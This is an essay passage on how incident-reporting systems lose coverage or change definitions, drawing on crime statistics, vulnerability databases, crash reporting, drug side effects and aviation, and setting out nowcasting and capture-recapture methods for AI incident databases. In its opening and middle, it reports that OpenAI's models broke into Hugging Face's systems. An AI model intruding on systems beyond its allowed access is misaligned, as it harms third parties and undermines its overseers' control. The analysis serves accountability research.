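Legal exposure can deter companies from reporting. Buie-Moltz quotes Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, as saying that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide vulnerabilities because they fear that reporting them would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown. He spoke after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Two days after the disclosure, two members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced a bill to give federal officials emergency powers over certain powerful AI systems. Laseter was arguing about incentives, and his warning is not evidence that any company has hidden anything. Shrishak (2023), whom Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote, proposes confidentiality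 and limited immunity from fines for people who report near misses.

Competition probably matters too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of legal risk, because a company worried about either would publish equally little. Wan and colleagues found that companies are most secretive about the data and computing power they use to train their models, and about how people use the models and with what effect. Verrecchia's theory would predict secrecy about training data, since rivals would like to know about it. But describing that data may also help people sue the company. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

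Security is a better reason for developers to delay a report than to never publish it. Stein-Perlman and colleagues warn that it is dangerous to share a security flaw or a method of misuse before it is fixed. After the fix, publishing is usually less risky. In her slides on Verrecchia's model, Christina Zhu says that companies should disclose more as the cost of disclosure falls over time, and she relates the model to research on late financial reports. Security can therefore explain a long delay, but it is a weaker excuse for a developer that has still published nothing long after the fix, unless the details would help someone attack other systems.

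Reporting also takes staff time. The Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose, and those that prepared their own reports for it and engaged more with its compilers scored considerably higher. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's effort considerably influences its score. A company could therefore score lower because it moved an employee to other work, without deciding to be more secretive.

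### What a developer gains by reporting

Brundage and colleagues argue that a developer that reports regularly can gain a reputation for finding and admitting its mistakes, but they add that readers would need other evidence to know whether the reports were complete. A developer could in principle earn that reputation by publishing its minor incidents and withholding the serious ones.

Customers can also reward openness. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers in the Index, all sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues found such companies consistently more open than those that sell to consumers or to both. Business customers may ask for more documentation before they buy. But with so few companies, the difference could come from something else the three have in common.

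The largest developers seem to have weaker reasons to stand out for transparency. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five scored members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues conjecture that major companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, these companies would lose something by being conspicuously silent but gain little from further disclosure once they look no worse than their peers. They could then all disclose less at the same time without any of them falling in the ranking.

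This is a guess from the positions of five companies, and Wan and colleagues did not test it. It also seems to conflict with another of their conclusions, that scores vary widely because companies give transparency different priority, not because of pressures common to the industry. Both could be true if common pressures affect only the largest companies, but five similar scores in one year are not enough to show that.

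A developer has a more immediate reason to publish when someone else might do so first. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's models and began its own forensic investigation, so OpenAI could not count on keeping the incident private, whatever its reasons for disclosing it. A developer faces much less of this pressure over a near miss inside its own laboratory, where it may hold all the evidence. Chris Parker, another professor whom Buie-Moltz quotes, compares AI failures to product defects that a manufacturer discovers but customers and regulators cannot see. He argues that companies need incentives to disclose such defects and credible consequences if they do not act.

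## What happened in older reporting systems

Police forces, security agencies, drug regulators and airlines have compiled incident reports for decades. In some of these fields, people could later use a second source, such as a household survey or death certificates, to check how the reporting had changed. AI incident databases rarely have such a second source, so the older systems are the best place to see how degradation works in practice.

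### Coverage loss in American crime figures

The FBI has collected crime figures from local police since 1929, although no federal law requires them to take part, according to USAFacts' *How is crime measured in the US?* Under the old system, in which police agencies mostly sent totals, the figures typically covered 98 per cent of the population, according to the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank. The FBI wanted to replace that system with the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), which collects details of each incident. The FBI's director approved the change in February 2016 and set a deadline of 1 January 2021, according to a speaker in the Bureau of Justice Statistics webinar *Generating National Estimates of Crime Using NIBRS Data*.

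Many agencies missed the deadline despite having almost five years' notice. BJS's *Variance Estimation* puts NIBRS coverage in 2021 at 65.7 per cent of the population. The Marshall Project's *What did FBI data say about crime in 2021?* (2022) reported that the police in New York City and Los Angeles sent no data, and that neither did most agencies in California, New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Florida. If crime had stayed the same everywhere and the missing places had average crime rates, the raw national total would have fallen by about a third.

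Elsewhere the change could have caused a false alarm. BJS figures show that NIBRS covered 16 per cent of Texans in 2016 and 98 per cent in 2021, while coverage in Minnesota went from 1 per cent to 100 per cent. Anyone who counted NIBRS incidents over those years would have seen a sharp rise in both states, even if crime had not increased.

The FBI protected readers from some of these errors by publishing quarterly national estimates only if at least 60 per cent of agencies had submitted data. Participation fell short in all four quarters of 2021, and in the last quarter only 9,881 of 18,818 agencies contributed, according to Crime and Justice News' *Lack of Police Reporting to FBI Blocks Estimated Crime Data*. The FBI therefore withheld the quarterly estimates.

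For the year as a whole, statisticians estimated what the missing agencies would have reported. FBI's *Crime in the Nation Summary* (2022) gave the overall message that crime "remained consistent", because none of the estimated national changes was statistically significant. But a change that is not significant may still be real. Missing data widens the margins of error, so a real change has to be larger before statisticians can distinguish it from noise. Coverage loss can therefore lead an agency to report stability even when it has adjusted for the missing data.

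Two other sources suggest the message was about right for violence as a whole but misleading for murder. In BJS's national household survey, the rate of violent crime barely changed, from 16.4 per 1,000 people aged 12 or over in 2020 to 16.5 in 2021. Death certificates, which do not depend on police reports, show 24,576 homicides in 2020 and 26,031 in 2021, about 6 per cent more. The FBI's own estimates also showed murder rising, but someone who read only the overall message would not have known this.

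Journalists noticed this degradation early. The Marshall Project published its list of missing places in June 2022, months before the annual estimates came out. The FBI accepted data in the old format again for 2022, and by the end of 2024 NIBRS itself covered 83 per cent of the population, according to the Council on Criminal Justice. That was still less than the old system had covered.

### Delay at the National Vulnerability Database

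The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a list of publicly known security flaws in software and hardware. Each flaw enters the list with an identifier called a CVE number. NIST's analysts then "enrich" the entry by adding details such as a severity score and the products affected, which security teams use to decide what to fix first.

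In February 2024 this work almost stopped, while new flaws kept arriving. The security company VulnCheck counted 12,720 entries added between 12 February and the second half of May, and found that NIST had not analysed 93 per cent of them. The total number of entries would have looked normal, but a count of only the flaws that NIST had rated as severe, or only those it had linked to a particular company's products, would have fallen steeply.

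Security specialists noticed within weeks, because the unprocessed entries were in the database with their dates, and NIST acknowledged the problem early in 2024. In April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it had never cleared the backlog. Its analysts had enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but submissions had risen by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our backlog keeps increasing too". Anyone who judged the database by how many entries its staff completed would have thought it was doing better than ever.

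NIST's solution was to stop trying to enrich every entry. Since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to certain entries, such as flaws in critical software. The others still appear in the database, with the label "Lowest Priority". NIST also moved the backlogged entries from before 1 March 2026 into "Not Scheduled", a category it will work on only as resources allow. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) described this as an admission that the two-year effort to catch up had failed.

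These changes can mislead anyone who follows the figures. A chart of entries awaiting analysis could show a sharp drop in April 2026 because NIST relabelled entries that nobody had analysed. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score to entries that already had one from the organisation that submitted them. If submitters score more leniently or more strictly than NIST's analysts, average severity will appear to change. NIST explained both changes publicly and updated its dashboard to show the status of every entry, so readers who check the source can avoid these mistakes.

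Many of the backlogged entries may now never get a NIST analysis, and statistical corrections for delay work only if the late reports eventually arrive.

### A new definition in a mandatory scheme

A legal duty to report makes it harder for companies to drop out, but the regulator can still change what they have to report. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. Automated driving systems, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, do all the driving under set conditions. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A company must report a crash that meets NHTSA's criteria if either system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

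At first the reporting criteria for automated driving systems covered almost any physical contact. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these, mostly because the incident was not on a public road, was not really a crash or happened while a human was driving. In one case a car had scraped its underside while turning into a car park. The researchers read the descriptions of the remaining 736 incidents and judged 78 per cent too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police.

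NHTSA narrowed the criteria on 16 June 2025. A crash that only damages property now has to be reported only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck something. If another car gently bumps a stationary robotaxi, the robotaxi's operator no longer has to report it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency had found such "fender benders" less useful for investigating defects. Companies also no longer have to file duplicate reports of a crash unless they have different information about it.

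Both changes reduce the number of reports even if the number of crashes stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues used NHTSA's data to look for trends in AI harm. They took 537 incidents for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, and rated their confidence in the increase as high because the source was authoritative. But the first five and a half months of 2025 fell under the old criteria and the rest under the new ones. The count still nearly doubled, so the direction is probably right, but the increase would probably have been larger under constant criteria.

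How much larger depends on how many crashes the new criteria exclude. Suppose they exclude 30 per cent (an invented figure) of the crashes that would previously have counted, and that crashes were spread evenly over the year. The old criteria would then have produced about 1,220 incidents in 2025, 2.3 times the total for 2024 instead of 1.9. The 78 per cent in Teoh and colleagues' study would be the wrong figure here, because NHTSA still requires reports of many crashes that nobody would report to the police.

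A safer comparison would use only crashes that count under both sets of criteria. For automated driving systems, these include crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Using fewer crashes would make the trend noisier, but the change of definition would not distort it in the same way.

NHTSA announced the amendment nearly two months before it took effect and publishes the data from before and after 16 June 2025 in separate files. It also warns users in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that the requirements changed. But in the September 2025 version of that web page, NHTSA said that the accompanying definitions still described the previous version of the order, even though it was already publishing data under the new criteria. A careful researcher who relied on those definitions could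 have misread the new files. NHTSA had updated the definitions by May 2026.

Another change, in June 2025, ended the requirement that companies file a report every month even if they had no crashes. This saves work, but a missing report used to be a sign that something had gone wrong. Now someone looking at the public data can't distinguish a company that had no crashes from one that failed to report them. However, NHTSA checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported.

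In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to a consent order with NHTSA after it failed to report fully on a crash in which its vehicle dragged a pedestrian. Manufacturers of Level 2 systems may also be unaware of a crash, since some cars send them little data and they have to rely on owners to tell them. A manufacturer with better data can therefore report more crashes even if its product is no more dangerous. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticized the amendment for ending some reporting while doing little about under-reporting.

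NHTSA treats the scheme as an early warning of defects and does not collect the mileage figures needed to compare companies fairly. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) likewise argues that crash counts suit surveillance but cannot support claims about comparative safety on their own. The scheme is mandatory, but calculating a crash rate still depends on companies publishing their mileage voluntarily. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate its crash rate. They could not do the same for its competitors, which publish little or nothing about mileage.

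### Police records and the crime survey in England and Wales

In England and Wales, a victim's report counts in the police crime figures only if the police record it as a crime. Since the early 1980s, a separate household survey, now called the Crime Survey for England and Wales, has asked people about crimes they experienced, whether or not they told the police. The survey leaves out some offences, such as murder and crimes against businesses, but for offences that both sources cover, it provides a check on the police figures that does not depend on police decisions.

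In January 2013 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published a comparison of police-recorded crime and survey estimates of crime. Between 2006/07 and 2011/12, recorded crime in the comparable categories fell by 33 per cent, while the survey estimate fell by only 17 per cent. The number of recorded crimes for each crime estimated by the survey therefore fell by about a fifth (0.67 ÷ 0.83 = 0.81).

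ONS suggested that the two series might have diverged because officers were following the national recording rules less closely. Regular external audits of crime recording had ended in 2007, near the start of the divergence. But victims might also have become less willing to contact the police, so the divergence did not prove that officers were at fault.

In late 2013 James Patrick, a constable in London's Metropolitan Police, told a parliamentary committee that officers were recording serious offences as lesser ones or not recording them at all. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" designation, a mark of quality, from police-recorded crime figures. They remained official statistics, and the government continued to publish them.

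Later that year the police inspectorate (HMIC) compared what victims had told forces with what those forces had recorded. In *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014), it estimated that the police failed to record 19 per cent of the crimes people reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 26 per cent for sexual offences and 33 per cent for violence.

The inspectorate measured the gap only once, so its audit could not show a decline. The ONS comparison showed that the two series had diverged, but not where reports were being lost. Together they are strong evidence that police recording had deteriorated, although they do not establish how much of the divergence this deterioration caused.

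Readers had been misled for about six years before ONS published its comparison, even though the survey results were public throughout. Under pressure from inspectors, forces then began to record more of what victims told them, and recorded violence rose sharply while the survey showed no similar increase. By the early 2020s the inspectorate estimated that forces were recording more than 90 per cent of reported crimes. Someone who followed only the police figures would first have overestimated the fall in crime and then seen a rise in violence that was largely a result of better recording.

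### Fading interest in drug side effects

Doctors, patients and drug companies report suspected side effects to medicines regulators. In 1984 J. C. P. Weber observed that the number of British reports about an anti-inflammatory painkiller rose until about the end of the drug's second year on the market and then declined, a pattern that became known as the Weber effect. The usual explanation is that doctors watch a new drug closely and report even minor problems, but lose interest once the side effects are familiar.

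If that is right, a drug could appear to become safer simply because it is no longer new. Comparing a drug in its second year with an older rival would also be unfair to the newer drug. But reports could also fall because patients who react badly tend to stop taking a drug, so those who remain may really have fewer side effects. Weber could not tell this apart from a loss of interest among doctors, because there was no full record of side effects to compare the reports with.

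Later studies disagree about how common the pattern is. Hartnell and Wilson (2004), in *Replication of the Weber Effect*, found it in voluntary American reports about the same class of painkillers. Hoffman and colleagues (2014) examined American reports on 62 drugs of many kinds, all approved between 2006 and 2010, and found that most of the drugs did not follow it.

The reporting system had changed in the meantime. Drug companies, which must legally pass on the reports they receive, now supply most of the American data, and patients can report online. These changes could explain why the pattern disappeared, but Weber's painkillers may also have been unusual from the start. Novelty may influence reporting, but the evidence does not justify correcting the figures for an assumed second-year peak.

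### Why pilots keep reporting

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. A United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same misunderstanding six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report such events. Few pilots wanted to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA, which had no power to punish them, to receive the reports instead. This became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

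A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report with their name and contact details on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may call for more information. They then remove anything that could identify the person and return the strip as proof that the person filed a report. This confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes.

Reporting can also protect the reporter from penalties. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will normally not fine the person responsible or suspend their licence if they reported the event to NASA within ten days, the violation was unintentional and they had committed no other violation in the previous five years. A pilot who accidentally flies at the wrong altitude can therefore protect themselves by filing a report. Many companies have the opposite incentive, because disclosing a mistake mainly creates trouble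 for them.

The scheme has lasted for half a century. NASA has received more than two million reports, with around 100,000 a year recently. Wei and Heim observe that few reporting systems succeed at both learning from incidents and punishing those responsible, because the threat of fines deters voluntary reporting. American aviation uses separate systems for separate purposes, and the FAA runs at least eight other voluntary programmes for groups such as dispatchers, technicians and flight attendants.

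NASA warns people not to use counts of reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to work out how common a problem is. It receives thousands of reports each year about aircraft at the wrong altitude, but it does not know whether these cover most such events or a small fraction. Near misses may seem more common in one region because pilots there know more about ASRS. NASA treats the number of reports about a type of event as the minimum number that happened.

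The protection that encourages people to report also affects what they report. Someone who may have broken a rule has more reason to file than someone who only saw a badly designed runway sign. If the FAA enforced a rule more strictly, reports about it could rise even if pilots broke it no more often. The total has also grown because airlines forward reports from their own safety programmes. ASRS is good evidence that a voluntary system can keep its contributors for decades, but not that its coverage has stayed constant.

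### Which features carry over to AI

| Case | What changed | How figures could mislead | What exposed or limited the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI crime figures, 2021 | Coverage fell from about 98% to 65.7% of the population | Estimates too uncertain to show a change became a message that crime was "consistent" | A known list of agencies and a 60% publication threshold |
| National Vulnerability Database, from February 2024 | Analysis fell far behind submissions | Fewer flaws with NIST ratings, despite more flaws | Unprocessed entries stayed visible |
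| NHTSA crash reports, June 2025 | The criteria excluded more minor crashes | A smaller increase than under constant criteria | An announced date and separate data files |
| Police-recorded crime, England and Wales | Police recorded a smaller share of crimes | A 33% fall, against 17% in the survey | A household survey, witnesses inside the police and an audit |
| Drug side-effect reports | Interest may fade after launch | A drug seems safer as it ages | Later studies of more drugs, with mixed results |
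| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Protection kept people reporting | Readers may mistake counts for rates | NASA's own warnings |

The staffing problem at NIST's National Vulnerability Database is the most directly relevant to AI incident databases, which also have limited staff time. But outsiders could measure NIST's backlog because submitted flaws appeared in the database before anyone analysed them. An AI incident database's queue of submissions would show only some of the incidents the database was missing.

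The FBI also had a list of about 18,800 agencies, so it knew which ones had not reported. Statisticians knew how many people each agency served and could estimate what the missing ones would have reported. There is no equivalent list of everyone who might report an AI incident. One could be made for a small group, such as the leading developers, but a missing report from one of them would not show how many incidents it had.

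A survey like the one that exposed the problem in England and Wales would be harder to run for AI harms, because people generally know when someone has burgled their house, but not always when software has refused them a loan. A survey could work better for harms that people notice themselves, such as fraud with a cloned voice, but only if it used the same questions every year.

NHTSA's scheme already covers a form of AI, and it shows that definitions can change even when reporting is mandatory. Any AI database could adopt its clear dates and separate files. The drug evidence is a weaker guide. Interest in a type of AI failure may well fade, but developers often replace a model after less than two years of use, so even a real Weber effect might not produce the same curve.

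ASRS relies on a regulator that can waive penalties for licensed professionals who report. Employees of AI companies usually have no licence to lose, and they may worry more about their employer or a lawsuit than about a regulator. An AI scheme modelled on ASRS would have to protect them from those threats, which NASA and the FAA never had to do.

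## Methods for detecting degradation

It is impossible to tell from a published total alone whether reporting has changed, so every check needs other information, such as the date of each entry, a second list, an old copy of a document or a set of events found independently. Epidemiologists developed many of these checks because doctors and laboratories also report late, incompletely and under changing rules.

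### Correcting for delay

If reporting delays are stable, an analyst can estimate how many recent events have yet to be recorded. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting. They took one simple method, the chain ladder, from insurers, who use it to estimate claims that customers have not yet made. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method step by step.

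The analyst first sorts events by when they happened and by how long they took to appear in the data. This gives a "reporting triangle", with gaps where entries are still to come. In the invented database below, half of all events appear in the quarter they happen, 30 per cent in the next and 20 per cent in the one after that. The analyst views it at the end of the fourth quarter.

| Quarter of event | Entered in same quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Total so far | Corrected total |
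|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 36 | 24 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 70 | 42 | – | 112 | 140 |
| 4 | 80 | – | – | 80 | 160 |

The analyst estimates that events rose in every quarter, although the totals so far peak in the second quarter and then fall by a third. The recent totals are incomplete because some reports arrive late. In the two complete rows, 50 per cent of events were reported in the quarter they occurred and 80 per cent by the end of the next. The analyst therefore divides the third quarter's 112 by 0.8 and the fourth quarter's 80 by 0.5, which gives estimates of 140 and 160.

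Johnson and colleagues' version also uses the incomplete rows to estimate the delays. To get a margin of error, they repeat the calculation for past dates and compare each result with the number of events that eventually appeared.

The correction can remove most of the error. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* compares daily estimates that several teams made during the winter of 2021–22. Most of their models reduced the error in the uncorrected figures by about 80 per cent.

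The simple method assumes that delays stay the same. Suppose the editors of the invented database fall behind in the fourth quarter, when 160 events happen, and the analyst still divides by 0.5.

| Share of fourth-quarter events entered on time | Entered so far | Corrected total | True events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| 40% | 64 | 128 | 160 |
| 30% | 48 | 96 | 160 |

In the last row, the analyst would report that events fell from 140 to 96 when they had risen to 160. Readers might also trust the wrong figure more because someone had corrected it.

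In November 2021, hospitals in the German state of Saxony were overwhelmed, and the share of admissions that they reported on time suddenly dropped. As a result, most of the models gave estimates of admissions that were too low. The organisers knew about the disruption and put a warning on their website. The risk of such underestimates is greatest when a system has more events than it can handle, which is also when people most need the true number.

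Some models allow reporting delays to change over time. Günther, Bender and colleagues built one for daily case counts in *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* (2020). Such a model can adjust to a gradual slowdown, but it will be less reliable if the slowdown started in the latest quarter, because a count of 48 entries added promptly could result from either fewer events or slower editors.

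The rest of the triangle may help distinguish these explanations. In the fourth quarter, the database should also have added 42 events from the third quarter and 24 from the second. If it added fewer of these too, the editors had probably slowed down. If it added the expected numbers, a real fall in events is more likely, although editors who dealt with their backlog before turning to new events would produce the same pattern.

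Analysts also have to decide how much past data to use. Johnson and colleagues found that doubling the amount improved their estimates for German COVID-19 admissions. In British norovirus data, however, delays seemed to have changed enough that recent data were more useful.

Very late entries can also distort estimates. Most of the German teams ignored delays of more than about 40 days, which probably explains why their estimates for two weeks earlier were too low. One team's results improved when it later reran its model with a limit of 80 days. AI incidents would need a much longer limit, since AIID was still adding an arrest from 2021 in 2026. Deleted entries can cause errors too. The state of Bremen deleted some hospital admissions in January 2022, so estimates made just before then were too high. An incident database that merges duplicates long after entering them would have the same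 problem.

Even a perfect correction cannot recover events that nobody ever reports.

### Measuring delay without bias

Averaging the delay for every disclosed incident makes delays look too short when an analyst is checking whether developers are taking longer to disclose. The dataset contains recent incidents only if someone disclosed them quickly, a problem known as right truncation.

*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes early 2020 estimates of COVID-19's incubation period, the time from infection to symptoms. The data left out people with long incubation periods who had not yet fallen ill. Correcting for this raised the average from 3.49 days to 4.69. The uncorrected figure implied that a 10-day quarantine would cover 99 per cent of cases, when 14 days were needed. In a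 fast-growing epidemic with long delays, the uncorrected average can be as little as half the true one.

Right truncation can make AI incident disclosure look as if it is getting faster. Suppose developers disclose half of their incidents after one month and the other half after 13 months, and this never changes. At the end of 2025, every incident from 2023 is public, and the average delay for that year is seven months. But the only public incidents from 2025 are those disclosed after one month. An analyst comparing the two years would think the average delay had fallen from seven months to one.

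A fairer comparison gives each year's incidents the same amount of time to be disclosed. The analyst would compare the 2023 incidents that were public at the end of 2023 with the 2025 incidents that were public at the end of 2025. The average delay is one month in both cases, so the analyst would correctly find no change. Detecting a change in the slowest disclosures, for instance from 13 months to 20, would require waiting longer.

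Grouping incidents by the year of disclosure ensures that none of the delays is unfinished, but growth in the number of incidents then distorts the average delay. Suppose developers disclose half of their incidents in the year they happen and half in the following year. If there are 100 incidents in 2024 and 200 in 2025, developers disclose 100 incidents from 2025 and 50 from 2024 during 2025, so two thirds of that year's disclosures look prompt although the true share is half. If the number of incidents stays at 200 in 2026, the prompt share falls to half, and disclosure appears to have slowed even though only the growth in incidents has stopped. Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping events by when they happened wherever possible, and correcting for right truncation.

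A single average also doesn't show which step is causing the delay. CDC suggests measuring the interval between any two steps in a reporting system. For an incident database, the steps could be the harm, the first news article, the submission and the published entry. If articles appear as quickly as before but entries take twice as long to publish after submission, the editors probably need more staff, and pressing developers to disclose faster would not help.

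### Estimating what two lists both missed

Delay correction uses one list of events, but with two lists an analyst can try to estimate how many events are missing from both. The method comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, tag them and release them, then later catch more and count how many have tags. If a fifth of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

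With incident databases, an entry that appears on both lists is like a tagged fish caught again. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ entries and share m of them, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total number of events is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one database has 100 incidents for a year, another has 150, and they share 30. The first database holds 30 of the second's 150 entries, or 20 per cent. If it also holds 20 per cent of all incidents, the total is 100 / 0.2, or 500. A year later, the databases again have 100 and 150 entries but share only 15. The estimated total doubles to 100 × 150 / 15, or 1,000, while the number of separate incidents in the merged lists rises only from 220 to 235.

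The estimates are less precise than they look because they depend on small overlaps. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses an adjusted formula, which adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result. This gives about 490 for the first year and 950 for the second. With the usual formula for the margin of error, the 95 per cent ranges are roughly 365 to 615 and 560 to 1,345. The increase is probably not due to chance alone, but the second estimate could be wrong by 40 per cent in either direction.

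According to the Dutch study, the estimate is valid only if both lists cover the same defined population, the analyst can match entries reliably, neither list depends on the other, and every event is equally likely to enter a given list.

AI incident databases could easily fail all of these. For example, AIID accepts near misses, while the OECD classes some of them as hazards. If an analyst compares AIID with only the OECD's incidents, those near misses will look like events the OECD overlooked, and the estimated total will be too high.

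Matching errors have a similar effect. If the two databases shared 30 incidents in the second year but the analyst recognised only 15 of them, the doubling from 500 to 1,000 would be entirely false. *The use of capture-recapture methods to provide better estimates of the burden*, a study of norovirus outbreaks linked to seafood in England, matched reports by the name and location of the establishment and counted outbreaks within two weeks of each other as the same one. An AI incident may have no location, and the report may not name the victim or even the AI product.

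### Lists that draw on the same news

AIID and AIM both rely heavily on news reports, so an incident that newspapers cover widely is more likely to enter both. This positive dependence increases the overlap between the two databases and lowers the estimated total number of incidents. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* points out that reporting therefore looks more complete than it is.

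Suppose that 500 incidents happen, newspapers cover 250 of them, and both databases use only newspapers. If the databases include 100 and 150 of those 250, selected independently, they will share about 60. The estimated total is then 100 × 150 / 60, or 250, which is the number of incidents that newspapers covered rather than the number that happened. If the number of incidents doubles to 1,000 the next year and newspapers again cover 250, the estimate will still be 250. The comparison can therefore detect a decline in the databases' coverage of the news, but not in the news coverage of AI incidents.

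Dependence can also be negative. If AIID's editors deliberately skipped incidents that AIM already had, the overlap would shrink and the estimate would be too high. A change in dependence could also look like degradation. In the example where the estimate rose from 500 to 1,000, the rise might have occurred because one database stopped copying some entries from the other.

With only two lists, an analyst cannot test whether they are independent, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* explains. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three. If lists A and B overlap much more among the events on a third list, C, than their sizes would suggest, the analyst has evidence that A and B are dependent and can try to model the dependence.

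Using more lists helps, but it does not make capture-recapture estimates reliable. In *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016) simulated 5,000 cases of disease and three surveillance systems that detected them in different ways. In some scenarios, one system referred cases to another, or older patients were more likely to be detected. None of the estimation methods was accurate in every scenario. In the most complicated scenario, methods that allowed for earlier detections came within 20 to 30 per cent of the true number. An error of that size would not hide a doubling of harm if it stayed the same from year to year, but it could easily hide a 10 per cent rise.

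When Braeye and colleagues randomly removed up to half of the cases from the lists, the methods that modelled dependence explicitly still gave stable estimates. An analyst using these methods could therefore see a list's count fall while the estimated total held steady, and conclude that the list had lost coverage. But real losses are often concentrated among particular reporters or kinds of event, rather than random.

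News-based records of violence and deaths are a closer comparison with AI incident reporting than hospital data. In *No News Is Good News*, Hendrix and Salehyan (2015) compared Associated Press and Agence France-Presse reports of conflict in Africa. They estimated that the two news agencies together captured about 76 per cent of events, and missed far fewer of the important ones. The true share could be lower, since events that are difficult for one agency to cover are often difficult for the other.

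*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) tries to allow for this dependence. It uses a database of 1,562 deadly incidents between 2014 and 2025, and sorts the sources named in each entry into international organisations, governments, charities and media. Its model does not treat these groups as independent, since journalists may copy government press releases. It estimates that the database contains 60 to 71 per cent of deadly incidents, and that small incidents are the most likely to be missing.

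The overall chance that an incident was reported seemed fairly constant over the years, but Zens and Sigman warn that two changes may have offset each other. Monitoring of large incidents may have improved while the average incident became smaller and so easier to miss. Coverage of AI incidents could likewise appear unchanged if better reporting of robotaxi crashes offset worse reporting of biased credit decisions.

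An analyst could copy this design by treating the news outlets cited in AIID as separate lists. However, the database's staff may record one source for an event and not look for others, which would make the overlaps between lists too small and the estimated total too high. Zens and Sigman acknowledge the same problem in their own data.

### Comparing like with like

Capture–recapture depends on events appearing in more than one source, so it is little use for documents such as system cards, since a model usually has only one. To check whether documentation has become less informative, an analyst can score old and new documents against the same indicators, such as whether the developer describes its tests for bias or states how much energy training used. The same people or software should rescore all the documents, because earlier scorers may have been stricter or more lenient.

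The analyst also has to search the same range of documents each time, because the choice of documents can change whether disclosure appears to be getting better or worse. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) scored 26 code-writing models on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, including privacy, pay and energy use. A language model answered five yes-or-no questions about each aspect and quoted the evidence for every "yes". In the model cards alone, large changes between releases included 14 declines in disclosure and 7 improvements. Adding the papers and other documents that the cards referred to changed this to 7 declines and 16 improvements.

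Following links creates its own errors, because a linked paper may describe an earlier version or a different model in the same family. Fixed indicators also become dated. A list from 2023 might not cover AI agents, so a developer that replaced an old test in its reports with several better ones would lose a point and gain none.

When the definition of an incident changes, the compiler can count incidents under both the old and new definitions for a while. Suppose the last quarter before the change had 120 incidents, and the next quarter has 150 under the old definition and 90 under the new one. The count rose by 25 per cent under the old definition, but comparing 120 with 90 would suggest a 25 per cent fall. Since the new definition keeps 60 per cent of incidents, the compiler can estimate that the earlier quarter would have had about 72 under it, and compare that figure with 90.

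This conversion is reliable only if the excluded incidents made up about the same share of the total before the overlap as during it. If the new rule excludes minor incidents, and these used to be a smaller share, 72 is too low. Reclassifying the old entries under the new rule avoids this assumption, but it takes more work and the old entries may lack the necessary details.

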